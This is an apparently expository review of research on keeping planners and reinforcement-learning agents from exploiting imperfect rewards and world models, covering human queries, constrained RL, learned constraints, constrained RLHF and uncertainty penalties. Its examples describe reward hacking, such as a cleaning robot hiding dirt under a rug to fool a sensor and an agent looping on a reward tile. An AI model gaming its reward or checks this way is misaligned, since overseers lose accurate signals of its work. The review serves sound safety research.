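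The delivery robot may need to ask a person which requirements it can drop. Suppose its planner finds that route B is too narrow. Its lists require it to visit the street on route B and to avoid both route A and the flower bed, so it cannot reach the door without breaking a requirement. If the program first picks route C, which crosses the flower bed, the robot asks whether it must use the street on route B and whether it must avoid the flower bed. The person says that it need not use the street but must avoid the flower bed. The program then picks route A, and the robot takes it once the person confirms that it need not avoid that route.

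The lists contain every state the person really wants the machine to visit or avoid, but also many that don't matter. Mechergui and Sreedharan considered simply picking out states with high or low rewards, but people also use rewards to suggest how to do a task, and they may leave out states they think the machine will always or never reach.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's published program for step 4 has a flaw. It requires the visits to a wanted state plus the slack to be at least zero, which is true of every policy because neither number can be negative. A working version needs a small positive threshold instead, but a threshold that is too high may exclude policies that reach the state only late or rarely.

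A more basic limitation is that the written reward plays no part after step 3. If several policies meet all the requirements, nothing makes the program choose the fastest. The machine may also miss improvements that the person would welcome. If the person thinks a car park is closed, it would be on the list of places to avoid, even if the robot could cut through it. As long as route B is open, the robot takes it and never asks about the shortcut. The effect resembles staying close to a reference policy, except that the reference is a plan the person imagined.

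The method also relies on the person having checked the reward against the best policies. An extension in the paper's appendix allows for people who have in mind a policy that is good but not the best. The machine must then list every state that some good policy visits as one it may have to visit, and every state that some good policy avoids as one it may have to avoid. Many states will be on both lists, and the machine would have to ask about each of them because no policy can both visit and avoid a state.

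### Results on grid worlds

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the main algorithm on five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes, with five random layouts per size. The robot had to reach a goal and avoid certain cells, and the person's model was wrong about details such as obstacles, doors or a moving walkway. The program answered the robot's questions from the true list of expectations. The table gives averages for the largest grid of each kind. The last column shows how many expectations a simplified version of inverse reward design violated.

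| Grid world | Size | Questions | Time (seconds) | Violations by the simplified baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11×11 | 14.25 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11×11 | 11.75 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12×12 | 4.44 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11×11 | 2.44 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9×9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.42 |

The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to 14.25 across all sizes, far below the number of cells. Expectation Alignment violated no expectations, as its design guarantees when both models and all the answers are correct. A second baseline, which asks questions to minimise the largest possible regret, solved none of the problems within its 30-minute limit because it had to compute too many candidate policies.

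The comparison with inverse reward design is weak evidence against the original method, because the baseline did not infer a range of possible rewards. It gave a high reward to every state on one list and a negative reward to every state on the other, then planned with those rewards in less than a second. It could not ask questions, so it could not find out which of the listed states mattered. The results are clearer evidence that asking about conflicts helps than they are of an advantage over inferring rewards.

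Computing time is also a concern. In the four-room task, increasing the number of cells from 25 to 144, less than sixfold, raised the time from 3.1 to 225 seconds, about 73-fold. Much of that time goes to solving separate linear programs for every state. Each program gets larger as the grid grows, so larger problems would need approximations.

The robot in these tests also had an exact copy of the person's mistaken model, which a real machine would have to learn. The guarantee also depends on the machine's own model. If a wall is missing from both maps, step 4 can return a route through it without using any slack or asking any questions.

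### Goals that people think are unavoidable

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, removes the need to know the person's model exactly. In its example, a tourist asks a guide for a way to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to cross the river and pass through the city centre. Both may be part of what the tourist wants from the trip, but the tourist doesn't mention them because they seem unavoidable. A guide who chooses the metro would get the tourist to the museum without crossing the river on the surface or passing through the city centre as the tourist expected.

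The paper defines a bottleneck as a state that every possible route to the goal passes through. The method assumes that any unstated goals are bottlenecks in the person's model. It starts with a set of models that the person might have and collects the bottlenecks of each. The set can be infinite, because whether a state is a bottleneck depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. With finitely many states, there are only finitely many combinations of possible transitions to check.

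To test whether a state is a bottleneck, the program gives a small reward for reaching the goal and a large penalty for visiting the state. If the best plan still has a positive return, the robot can reach the goal without visiting the state, so the state is not a bottleneck. The program then works out which groups of bottlenecks the robot can visit on a single trip to the goal. If the robot can visit them all, it does so without asking.

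Otherwise, the program plans its questions as a separate Markov decision process, in which each state records the answers so far and each question has a cost. Questioning stops when the robot can visit all the bottlenecks that the person hasn't ruled out, or when it can't visit all those that the person has confirmed. Tulli and colleagues prove that the robot should first ask about bottlenecks that it can't visit at all. If the person wants one of these, no plan will work and the questioning can end. If not, the robot can ignore that bottleneck, but it would have had to ask about it eventually.

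They compared this strategy with asking about every candidate in four kinds of grid world. On 4×4 grids, it needed an average of 2.0 to 3.3 questions, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for asking about everything. On 8×8 grids, it needed 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the environments, but in the fourth both strategies needed 3.2. With just three trials per configuration, some of the differences on 6×6 grids were not statistically significant.

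Planning the questions can take a lot of computation. Each candidate is confirmed, ruled out or still open, so ten candidates give 59,049 possible records of the answers and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Removing the bottlenecks that the robot can't visit makes the problem smaller, but on 8×8 grids this pruning alone took more than five minutes. The method also covers only states that the person wants the robot to visit, so it would not reveal an unstated wish for the robot to keep off the flowers.

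As in the earlier experiments, a program answered the robot's questions. Tulli and colleagues assume that people can recognise an unstated goal when the robot asks about it, even if they could not have listed it beforehand. They plan studies with real users to measure the burden of answering and find out whether people would accept more questions in return for a more efficient robot.

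## The case for writing limits down as constraints

A designer who knows what a machine must avoid can write those limits down as constraints, and the planner can then maximise the proxy reward within them. Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed making this the standard formal approach to keeping a machine safe while it learns by trial and error, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Other researchers value constraints mainly as a way to specify behaviour, because a designer may find a limit easier to state than a reward that balances every concern.

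### Budgets for expected cost

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds one or more cost functions C₁, …, C_K, which assign costs to states and actions just as the reward function assigns rewards, and a budget d for each. The planner must

maximise J(π, proxy) subject to J(π, C_k) ≤ d_k for every k.

Here J(π, C_k) is the policy's expected discounted cost, and the allowed set contains every policy that keeps all its expected costs within budget. Each expected cost is a weighted sum of occupancies, so in a small environment with known transition probabilities, the planner can add the budgets to the linear program for visit counts and solve it exactly.

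Suppose the delivery robot has a corrected map and chooses among routes A, B and C, and each trip across the flower bed counts as 1 against a budget. With a budget of 0, it takes B. With a budget of 0.1, the best policy takes C on a random tenth of its trips and B on the rest, for a predicted return of 7.2 and a true return of 5.3. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but a constrained one may not. The planner uses up the whole budget whenever this raises the proxy return, so the designer should expect as much bad behaviour as the budget permits.

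### Multipliers that rise while a budget is exceeded

Larger problems rule out an exact solution, so most programs turn each budget into a penalty that adjusts during training. They combine the return and the costs in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π, proxy) − Σ λ_k × [J(π, C_k) − d_k].

The number λ_k, which cannot be negative, is a Lagrange multiplier. It acts as the price of one unit of cost k. Training looks for the policy that maximises L and the multipliers that minimise it, by repeating three steps:

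1. Run the current policy and estimate its expected costs.
2. Improve the policy with a standard reinforcement-learning method, using the proxy reward minus each cost times its multiplier.
3. Raise each multiplier in proportion to the amount by which its cost exceeds the budget, or lower it in proportion to the unspent budget, but never below zero.

For the delivery robot with a budget of 0.1, suppose the multiplier starts at 0 and changes by the full excess each round. The planner picks C while the multiplier is below 2, because C's predicted return is 2 higher than B's. Three rounds on C raise the multiplier to 2.7, and the planner switches to B. The multiplier then falls by 0.1 per round until it drops below 2, when the planner returns to C for one round. From then on, it picks C in one round out of every ten.

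The average over many rounds meets the budget, but a designer who stopped training at the wrong moment would get a robot that always crosses the flower bed. Real training changes the policy more gradually but has the same weakness. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, acknowledge that the method guarantees convergence only for the averages of the policies and multipliers, not for the final ones. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) develops a variant for language models whose final policy provably converges.

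A fixed penalty could not produce the required mixture either. The planner would take the same route on every trip unless the penalty were exactly 2, and even then nothing would make it cross on one trip in ten.

### Limiting each update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that is meant to keep every policy within a cost limit throughout training. Each update chooses the policy with the largest estimated gain in return among those whose estimated cost is within the limit and whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most a small δ. The limit on divergence keeps the estimates reliable, because they come from data collected under the current policy. Unlike a penalty for leaving a trusted reference policy, it lets the policy move far from its starting point over many updates.

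The program calculates new multipliers at each update, so they cannot lag behind the policy. If an earlier error has left the policy over the cost limit and no permitted update would bring it back under, the program temporarily ignores the reward and only reduces the cost.

Because the estimates are imperfect, an update can still exceed the budget. Achiam and colleagues prove that the excess is at most

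√(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²,

for costs without the factor 1 − γ. Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action before returning to the old one. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the total cost can never exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.07.

The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. Simulated robots had to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. Constrained Policy Optimization kept costs near the limit in every task. The ordinary Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end, but often overshot or overcorrected during training. One four-legged robot trained this way roughly respected its limit until it learned to run, and then its costs rose faster than the multiplier.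 Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in simpler tasks but could greatly reduce the return.

With fixed penalties, the results depended heavily on the penalty's size. The four-legged robot incurred huge costs in the circle task when the penalty coefficient was 1, and it never learned to earn any reward when the coefficient was 5.

### Stating a rate instead of a price

Roy and colleagues did their work at the games company Ubisoft, where designers want computer-controlled characters to behave believably as well as win. Ubisoft gives the example of a character that jumps too often. A designer would struggle to say how many points of reward to subtract for each jump, but could easily require that the character jump at most 10% of the time.

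Roy and colleagues make such requests possible by using costs that equal 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The normalised expected cost is then the share of discounted time in which the behaviour occurs, and the budget is a rate between 0 and 1. With costs on an arbitrary scale, a designer may first have to train an unconstrained policy to find out what range of budgets makes sense.

The researchers also tested how hard it is to find the right penalty weights by trial and error. A character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. The researchers tried seven weights for each requirement, in every combination. With only the marker requirement, all seven weights met it and many also performed well. With the lava requirement added, only 2 of 49 runs produced good policies, and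 with the energy requirement added as well, none of 343 did. A finer search might have found some, but each new requirement multiplies the number of combinations by seven.

The Lagrangian method met the limits when the researchers imposed them one at a time. With five at once, the character obeyed all of them but never learned to reach its goal, because it settled into a safe routine that it could hardly leave without breaking a limit. Adding a constraint that it reach the goal in 99% of episodes solved this. Training was faster when the multiplier for that constraint also increased the weight on the main reward.

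A limit that is impossible to meet can make training fail. When a character was required never to touch the ground, the multiplier on that constraint kept growing until learning collapsed. Making the weights on the reward and all the constraints add up to one fixed this. Constraints spare the designer from searching for penalty weights, but the training method still has to handle impossible limits.

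### Limits learned from demonstrations

A designer may be unable to express a limit mathematically even though experts follow it. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that earns more reward the sooner it reaches a goal across a river. The lower of two bridges is quicker, but in the real world a lion there attacks anyone who crosses, so an expert takes the upper one. The simulator has no lion, so a planner trained in it takes the lower bridge. Their method infers from the expert's detour that the lower bridge is off limits, without learning why. A learned limit can therefore compensate for a gap in the world model as well as in the reward.

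The method assumes that the expert chooses among permitted paths with probability proportional to exp(β × return), the same model that inverse reward design uses for designers. Suppose the lower bridge has a return of 10, the upper bridge has a return of 8, and β = 1. The expert would take the upper bridge with probability 0.12 if both were permitted, and with probability 1 if the lower one were forbidden. One observed trip over the upper bridge is therefore about 8 times as likely if the lower bridge is forbidden, and three such trips are about 590 times as likely.

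The method also favours few limits, because forbidding every path the expert didn't take would fit the demonstrations at least as well as a smaller set of limits. A neural network estimates whether each state and action is permitted, and a Lagrangian method trains a policy under those estimated limits. The network then lowers its estimates for states and actions that appear in this policy's behaviour but not the expert's, and the two steps repeat.

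Anwar and colleagues tested the method on a form of reward hacking. An agent was meant to go clockwise around a track and earned 3 points each time it drove onto a dollar tile. Without limits, it went back and forth on one tile and earned more than the expert. With the learned limits, it matched the expert's performance. They also applied limits learned from a four-legged robot to a simpler robot and to a four-legged one with two disabled legs. Both performed at expert level. Two other ways of learning the limits also prevented violations, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less than robots trained without limits.

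The theory covers only deterministic environments and limits that an expert never breaks. If one courier in a thousand crosses the flower bed, any set of limits that forbids crossing has a likelihood of zero, although a neural network fitted to the data would be less strict. The method also treats every detour that lowers the reward as evidence of a limit, so an expert who avoids the lower bridge out of habit would teach the planner to avoid it too.

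### Constraints for language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the proxy reward comes from a reward model fitted to human judgements. When they combine several reward models for different qualities, they again have to choose weights. Each reward model also stops tracking quality above a certain score, which Moskovitz and colleagues call the proxy point and use as a threshold in a constrained problem.

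The researchers tested the idea by training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday dialogues. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other text-quality measures in place of human ratings. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell. Because the rewards were correlated, the best pair of limits on the two rewards differed from the values at which the average peaked in the separate runs.

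The most literal version maximised both rewards while capping each at its proxy point. It performed worse than two other constrained versions, probably because its training was unstable. The best version held each reward at its proxy point while staying as close as possible to the original model. Another required each reward to reach at least its proxy point and did nearly as well, although the intent score kept rising past that point.

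Thresholds set 10% too high or too low gave worse results, so the method depends on locating the proxy points accurately. This requires some access to the true evaluation, either over several preliminary runs or through repeated checks during a single run.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to GRPO, a widely used training method. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Adding the reward and penalties together before this step gives the terms that vary more a greater influence than their multipliers imply. For example, if the reward's standard deviation is ten times the cost's, equal multipliers act like weights of ten to one. Constrained GRPO therefore standardises the reward and each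 cost separately before combining them.

The researchers tested this approach on a driving benchmark with a 3-billion-parameter model. The constraints required the planned drives to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and go in the right direction, each in 99% of scenes. A scene's overall score is zero if the plan breaks any of these rules or ignores a traffic light.

| Training method | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes | Stayed on drivable area, real scenes |
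|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| GRPO on the overall score | 0.612 | 0.381 | 80.0% |
| GRPO with the best fixed weights | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% |
| Constrained, combined before standardising | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| Constrained, standardised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |
| PPO with Lagrange multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |

Training with constraints clearly beat training with fixed weights and training on the overall score. Much of the advantage comes from the multipliers, since PPO, an older training method, also did well with them. But the model did not meet all its limits. On real scenes it stayed on the drivable area 92.8% of the time and avoided at-fault collisions 95.7% of the time, and on synthetic scenes these rates fell to 83.0% and 85.3%.

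Girgis and colleagues rewarded short reasoning on school mathematics problems and made correctness a constraint. A model with 7 billion parameters trained this way answered 88.7% correctly, compared with 76.8% for GDPO, a related method without constraints. GDPO's answers were half as long, so it had given up correctness for brevity.

### The cleaning gridworld

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) appears to test a constraint directly against reward hacking. In its experiment, a robot moves around a 5×5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin, one unit at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts cells that don't look dirty, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin.

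| Final run | Trained on the sensor alone | Trained with a cost for cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 23 | 23 |
| True reward | 0 | 2 |
| Times the robot covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

The sensor could not distinguish the two robots, although only one had delivered any dirt. Cheating and honest cleaning can both earn a high proxy reward on other layouts too. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written cheating policy averaged a proxy reward of 24.0 and a true reward of 0, while an honest policy averaged a proxy reward of 23.9 and a true reward of 3.6.

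However, the method subtracts a fixed penalty of 2 each time the robot covers dirt, and another 2 if the robot is still holding dirt when the episode ends. It has no budget, and the multiplier never changes. Osei acknowledges this and leaves an enforced limit for future work. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) takes an intermediate approach for language models, applying a fixed multiplier only when the average cost of a batch exceeds a threshold.

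The experiment also cannot show how much the penalty contributed. The penalised robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The paper describes no such demonstrations for the other robot. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations and the penalised robot's true reward fell back towards that of the unpenalised one, so the penalty alone was probably not enough. Each result comes from a single final run on one layout.

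Osei proves that in this environment the gain in proxy reward equals the true reward plus the number of cheating events. A hard limit of K events would therefore guarantee a true reward of at least the proxy gain minus K in every episode, provided the cost function covers every way to cheat.

The reported numbers have two inconsistencies. The penalised robot's proxy gain of 3 and true reward of 2 imply that it abandoned one pickup, but according to the discussion it abandoned none. The grid starts with 20 clean cells, so the other robot's final score of 23 implies a gain of 3, but the paper reports 2.

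### Whether constraints only move the problem

Osei could list every form of cheating because the grid allowed only two. The main objection to constraints is that designers of real systems cannot do this, so they replace the problem of writing a correct reward with the problem of writing a complete list of limits. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that when a designer blocks one bad behaviour, the next-best option may be a very similar behaviour that the block doesn't cover. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* applies this argument to maximising a reward subject to constraints. The blocked behaviour was probably attractive because it scored highly, and close variants are likely to score highly too.

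The theory of hackable rewards supports this objection. If some policy stays strictly below every budget, small changes to it also stay within budget, so the allowed set contains an open subset. By Skalse and colleagues' theorem, almost any imperfect proxy is then still hackable within the allowed set. Constraints can remove the worst policies, but the planner may still choose badly among the rest.

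Defenders of constraints reply that designers do not need a complete description of what they want. Anwar and colleagues observe that most rewards amount to doing one thing while not doing certain others, and that the task is often easy to encode. To define a cost in Roy and colleagues' method, designers need only a way to detect the unwanted behaviour. Some limits also apply to many tasks, as a speed limit applies to every vehicle, so designers can state or learn them once and reuse them.

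This reply is convincing for known, detectable harms such as collisions, but much weaker for harms that nobody foresaw. If no one thinks of flower beds, no budget covers them and route C stays in the allowed set. A planner that stays near the couriers' behaviour would have some reason to avoid that route. Ubisoft acknowledges that designers still have to define the costs and thresholds. If a program learns the costs from human judgements, the learned costs become another proxy, and the planner may find harmful behaviour that the cost model rates as safe.

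### Limits on average and limits every time

Even with the right costs, a designer must decide how strictly each limit applies. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say the field is hard to understand partly because constraints can be expressed in many ways. The standard budget limits the average cost, so a robot with a budget of 0.1 may cross the flower bed on one trip in ten. If costs cannot be negative, a budget of zero means the robot must never cross. But Anwar and colleagues had to train with a small positive budget, because their network never gave any action a cost of exactly zero.

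A limit on average harm can also allow rare disasters. A chatbot that does 0.1 units of harm in every reply has the same average as one that does 100 units in one reply out of 1,000 and none in the rest. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues raise this objection in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) to Safe RLHF, which trains separate models of helpfulness and harm and limits the average predicted harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes a similar trade-off between helpfulness and harm while the model generates its answers, without retraining it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the limit on average harm to hold with high probability despite the finite data. This guards against sampling error but still allows a rare disaster if the average stays under the limit.

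Chittepu and colleagues instead compare the whole distribution of harm with a reference policy's. Ideally, the new policy's worst 1% of replies would be no worse than the reference policy's worst 1%, and the same would hold at every other level. In tests, their method produced less harmful replies than Safe RLHF while staying competitive on helpfulness. However, the training constraint adds up the improvements at levels where the new policy is better and ignores the levels where it is worse. A policy could therefore satisfy the constraint with many small improvements even if its most harmful replies got worse, and the researchers note that their measure does not guarantee improvement at every level. Giving more weight to the most harmful replies reduces this risk.

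*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) applies the limit to each whole episode and gives no reward for an episode that breaks it. This is stricter than limiting the average, but a planner that maximises expected reward may still choose a policy that sometimes breaks the limit. For example, a route that earns 9 when it stays within the limit, but breaks it on one trip in five, has an expected reward of 7.2. The planner would prefer it to a route that always stays within the limit and earns 7. Strict limits can also make learning harder. In the driving experiments, training directly on the overall score, which drops to zero after any violation, gave worse results than imitation alone. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to a loss of learning signal, because a plan that breaks one rule gets the same score as a plan that breaks them all.

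## The case for keeping plans where the world model is reliable

A plan can obey every written constraint in the world model and still break one in reality, because the planner checks the constraints against the model's predictions. Some researchers therefore limit the planner to plans whose outcomes the model is likely to predict correctly. This allows more new behaviour than a penalty for departing from a trusted policy, since a model can often predict the results of untried actions.

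### Why a longer search can end in a worse plan

Many planners that search a world model at run time, including the one in the two-room test, use the cross-entropy method (CEM). In each round, CEM draws action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, then fits a new Gaussian to the sequences whose predicted end states are closest to the goal. After the last round, the machine carries out the mean of the final Gaussian.

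A related planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), gives more weight to candidates with better scores.

The plan with the highest predicted score tends to be one that the model overrates, even if the model has no overall bias. Suppose every plan is worth 5, and the model's prediction for each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The highest prediction averages 5.5 with two plans to choose from, and almost 6 with ten. In *SAFER*, a paper on self-driving cars, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this effect, known as the optimizer's curse. If the model's error on each fixed candidate averages zero, the planner's average overestimate of its chosen plan is at least as large as the average value it loses by not choosing the best one.

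They also prove that this loss is at most the model's error on the chosen plan minus its error on the best plan, so errors on other plans don't affect the limit. The delivery robot's map overrates route D by 10 and rates route B correctly, so the loss from choosing D instead of B is at most 10. The actual loss is 7.

The problem can get worse as CEM's search goes on. Early candidates differ greatly in quality, so the model's scores can separate them despite its errors. Later candidates all score well, and the differences between their scores come increasingly from those errors. Tian and colleagues measured this on the two-room Wall task by carrying out 50 candidates from a given round. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs in round 10, but only 44% did in round 20. After 30 rounds, CEM's final plan failed on 52% of the problems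 that an earlier plan had solved.

### Penalising or cutting off uncertain predictions

Two papers from 2020 developed the standard ways to discourage a planner from relying on uncertain predictions. Both concern offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can't correct its model by trying things out.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward r with

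r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a),

where u(s, a) is an upper limit on the model's error about what follows action a in state s. The weight λ converts that error into a loss of return. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no state is worth more than 100. If the model assigns 1% of the probability to the wrong next states, the return can change by at most 0.99 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.99. Subtracting this amount at each step gives a penalised return that never exceeds the true return, so a planner can't gain by exploiting the model's errors.

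The policy with the highest penalised return earns at least the true return of any other policy minus twice that other policy's total penalty. The model is usually accurate where the policy that produced the data goes, so that policy's penalty should be small and the chosen policy should do nearly as well. This guarantee depends on the model's error where a policy actually goes, whereas the safe horizon depends on the model's worst error anywhere.

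Computing a true upper limit on the error requires knowing the real environment, so Yu and colleagues use an estimate. They train several neural networks to predict the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction, then use the largest uncertainty as u. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they tune λ.

To test whether the method could go beyond its data, the researchers recorded simulated robots learning to run forward, then changed the reward so that one robot had to jump while running and another had to run at a 30-degree angle. The table gives average returns.

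| Task | Best episode in the data | Best method that stays close to the data | Model without a penalty | Model with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping | 1,808.6 | 1,069.9 | 2,971.4 | 4,016.6 |
| Running at an angle | 2,311.9 | 2,333 | 13.6 | 2,530.9 |

The penalty made the model useful for behaviour that the recordings did not contain, but it did not help on every dataset. On a dataset that mixed expert and weaker behaviour by a one-legged robot, the method scored 23.7 with the penalty and 56.0 without it, while plain imitation scored 111.9. An expert scores about 100.

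*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. It trains four networks and compares their predictions for each state-action pair. If any two predictions differ by more than a threshold, the method marks the state-action pair as unknown. In the planner's version of the world, an unknown pair leads to a state called HALT, which the machine can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step.

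The cut-off loses little reward if the best policy takes a long time to reach states where the model is unreliable. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss from reaching them after 100 steps is 37% of the bound for reaching them immediately. A gradual penalty is more flexible because it lets the planner pass through a few uncertain states when the expected reward beyond them is high enough.

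Kidambi and colleagues compared their method with a planner that used the learned model without a safeguard. On three of four simulated robots, the unguarded planner's real return could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement, while their method improved almost steadily. However, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the released code had no absorbing HALT state and used a penalty that differed significantly from the published one. The experiments are therefore better evidence for caution about uncertain predictions in general than for the published construction.

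The method also depended heavily on its data. The one-legged robot scored 3,642 when it learned from a partly trained policy's behaviour and 2,354 when it learned from random behaviour. Qu and colleagues describe the same limitation for cars, where a planner that stays within the situations its model has learned can hardly improve on the driving in the data.

Researchers still use both designs. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the gradual penalty to policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a simulated run when it enters an unreliable region and gives zero reward from then on instead of a large penalty.

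Both designs rely on networks being uncertain, or disagreeing, where they are wrong, but networks trained on the same faulty data may confidently agree on a wrong answer. If every copy of the delivery robot's map lacks the wall, all of them predict an open path and route D incurs no penalty. On Wall, where the training data contained wrong position labels, Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five versions of the world model. The success rate of CEM's final plan rose from 0.39 to 0.61, so the penalty helped avoid some false plans, but many plans still failed.

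### Restricting which plans the planner proposes

A planner can also avoid unreliable predictions by proposing plans that resemble the model's training data. CEM normally proposes plans without using those data. When it plans for a four-legged robot with eight joints, its first candidate plans send unrelated random commands to each joint, which makes the robot twitch. The model was trained on data from walking robots, so its predictions for these plans are unreliable.

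Crosby and colleagues start from the action sequence that the robot's existing policy proposes. In their simulated tasks, each sequence has ten actions of six numbers each, 60 numbers in all. They analyse how these numbers vary together in recorded behaviour and find that 13 directions account for 98% of the variation. The planner then varies the proposed sequence along those 13 directions, which keeps the movements coordinated.

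On four of the tasks, the policy alone succeeded 65.2% of the time. Adding a planner that varied the policy's actions with generic smooth noise raised this to 76.2%, and using the learned directions instead raised it to 80.9%. The rest of the system was the same in both versions, so the choice of proposals accounts for the 4.7-percentage-point difference.

The planner can still do harm. Over 3,000 trials on the full set of tasks, it succeeded in 369 that the policy would have failed and failed in 102 that the policy would have completed. In one task, the world model wrongly predicted successful grasps of a thin wine bottle, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over.

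A real robot's success rate at opening a lunchbox rose from 40% (120 trials) to 60% (50 trials). The monitor had triggered the planner in all 20 of the remaining failures, so the system detected the problem each time but could not correct it.

In *Skill-JEPA*, Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to compress each block of four actions into a code, called a skill, and to turn the skill back into actions. The same skill can produce different actions in different states, so one skill can represent a sensible leg movement whatever position the legs are in. The world model learns to predict the effects of skills, and the planner searches over sequences of skills instead of sequences of actions.

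During training, a KL penalty pulls the skills towards the same Gaussian distribution that the planner uses for its first candidates. The researchers prove that, in each state,

average error on the first candidates ≤ average error on the training skills + B × √(KL/2),

where B is the largest possible prediction error and KL is the divergence between the skills in the data for that state and the planner's starting distribution. For example, a divergence of 0.02 adds at most a tenth of B.

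With the same data and planner, using skills instead of raw actions raised success across four tasks and three world models from 87% to 92% on goals 20 steps away, and from 42% to 62% on goals 80 steps away. A four-legged robot in a maze reached goals two cells away 38% of the time with skills and 0.4% of the time with raw actions.

These gains depended on the KL penalty. Without it, skills did no better than raw actions on one task and clearly worse on the other three. Starting the planner from a Gaussian with the overall mean and spread of those skills did not fix this. A skill that is common in the data as a whole may never occur in a particular state, so the model can still be unreliable there. With the penalty, the model was usually more accurate on the planner's first candidates, though no more accurate on its training data.

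Starting a search with plans where the world model is reliable does not ensure that later rounds stay there. In a two-room task with goals 80 steps away, choosing the best of the first candidates succeeded 94% of the time, but refining them with the cross-entropy method (CEM) lowered this to 69%.

### Models of feasible actions

Sometimes a designer has a separate test of whether an action is feasible in a given state, meaning that it breaks no hard limit and does not make a later violation inevitable. When there are only a few possible actions, the planner can remove those that fail. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, the planner commonly replaces a failed action with a safe default, samples another, or uses the nearest feasible action. The nearest feasible action may perform badly. For example, if a car can pass an obstacle on either side, the smallest change that avoids a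 collision may put it on the slower side.

In *Learning to Generate All Feasible Actions*, Theile, Bernardini and colleagues (2023) train a generator that turns each code into a feasible action. They train it to cover the whole feasible set evenly, including separate regions such as the two sides of an obstacle. A second program can then learn which code earns the most reward. The generator learns from the feasibility test alone, without moving a real machine, and designers can reuse it for other goals under the same limits.

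The paper develops only the generator and leaves the choice of the best action to future work. Its guarantee holds only if the generator never produces an infeasible action and the feasibility test is correct. A test based on the delivery robot's faulty map would classify driving into the wall as feasible.

### Reading the actions back from the predictions

Tian and colleagues check whether the actions in each whole candidate plan are consistent with their predicted effects. Their round-trip check uses an inverse model, a small neural network that infers which action would move the machine from one state to the next. If the plan contains large movements but the inverse model infers small ones from the predicted states, the check penalizes the plan. The check applies to every candidate during the search, so it also influences which plans the planner tries next.

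The tested world models predict one state for every five actions. Two consecutive states don't determine the five actions between them, because moving and then waiting may end in the same place as waiting and then moving. The inverse model therefore infers only the sum of the actions. In one task it predicted the sums almost perfectly, while a network trained to infer the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

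The planner minimises

predicted cost + weight × average squared mismatch between planned and inferred sums.

Suppose a false plan has a predicted cost of 0.05 and a mismatch of 0.8, while a plan that works has a predicted cost of 0.10 and a mismatch of 0.2. With the mismatch weighted by 0.1, the totals are 0.13 and 0.12, so the planner chooses the plan that works. The actual method adjusts the weight each round based on the spread of costs and mismatches among the candidates.

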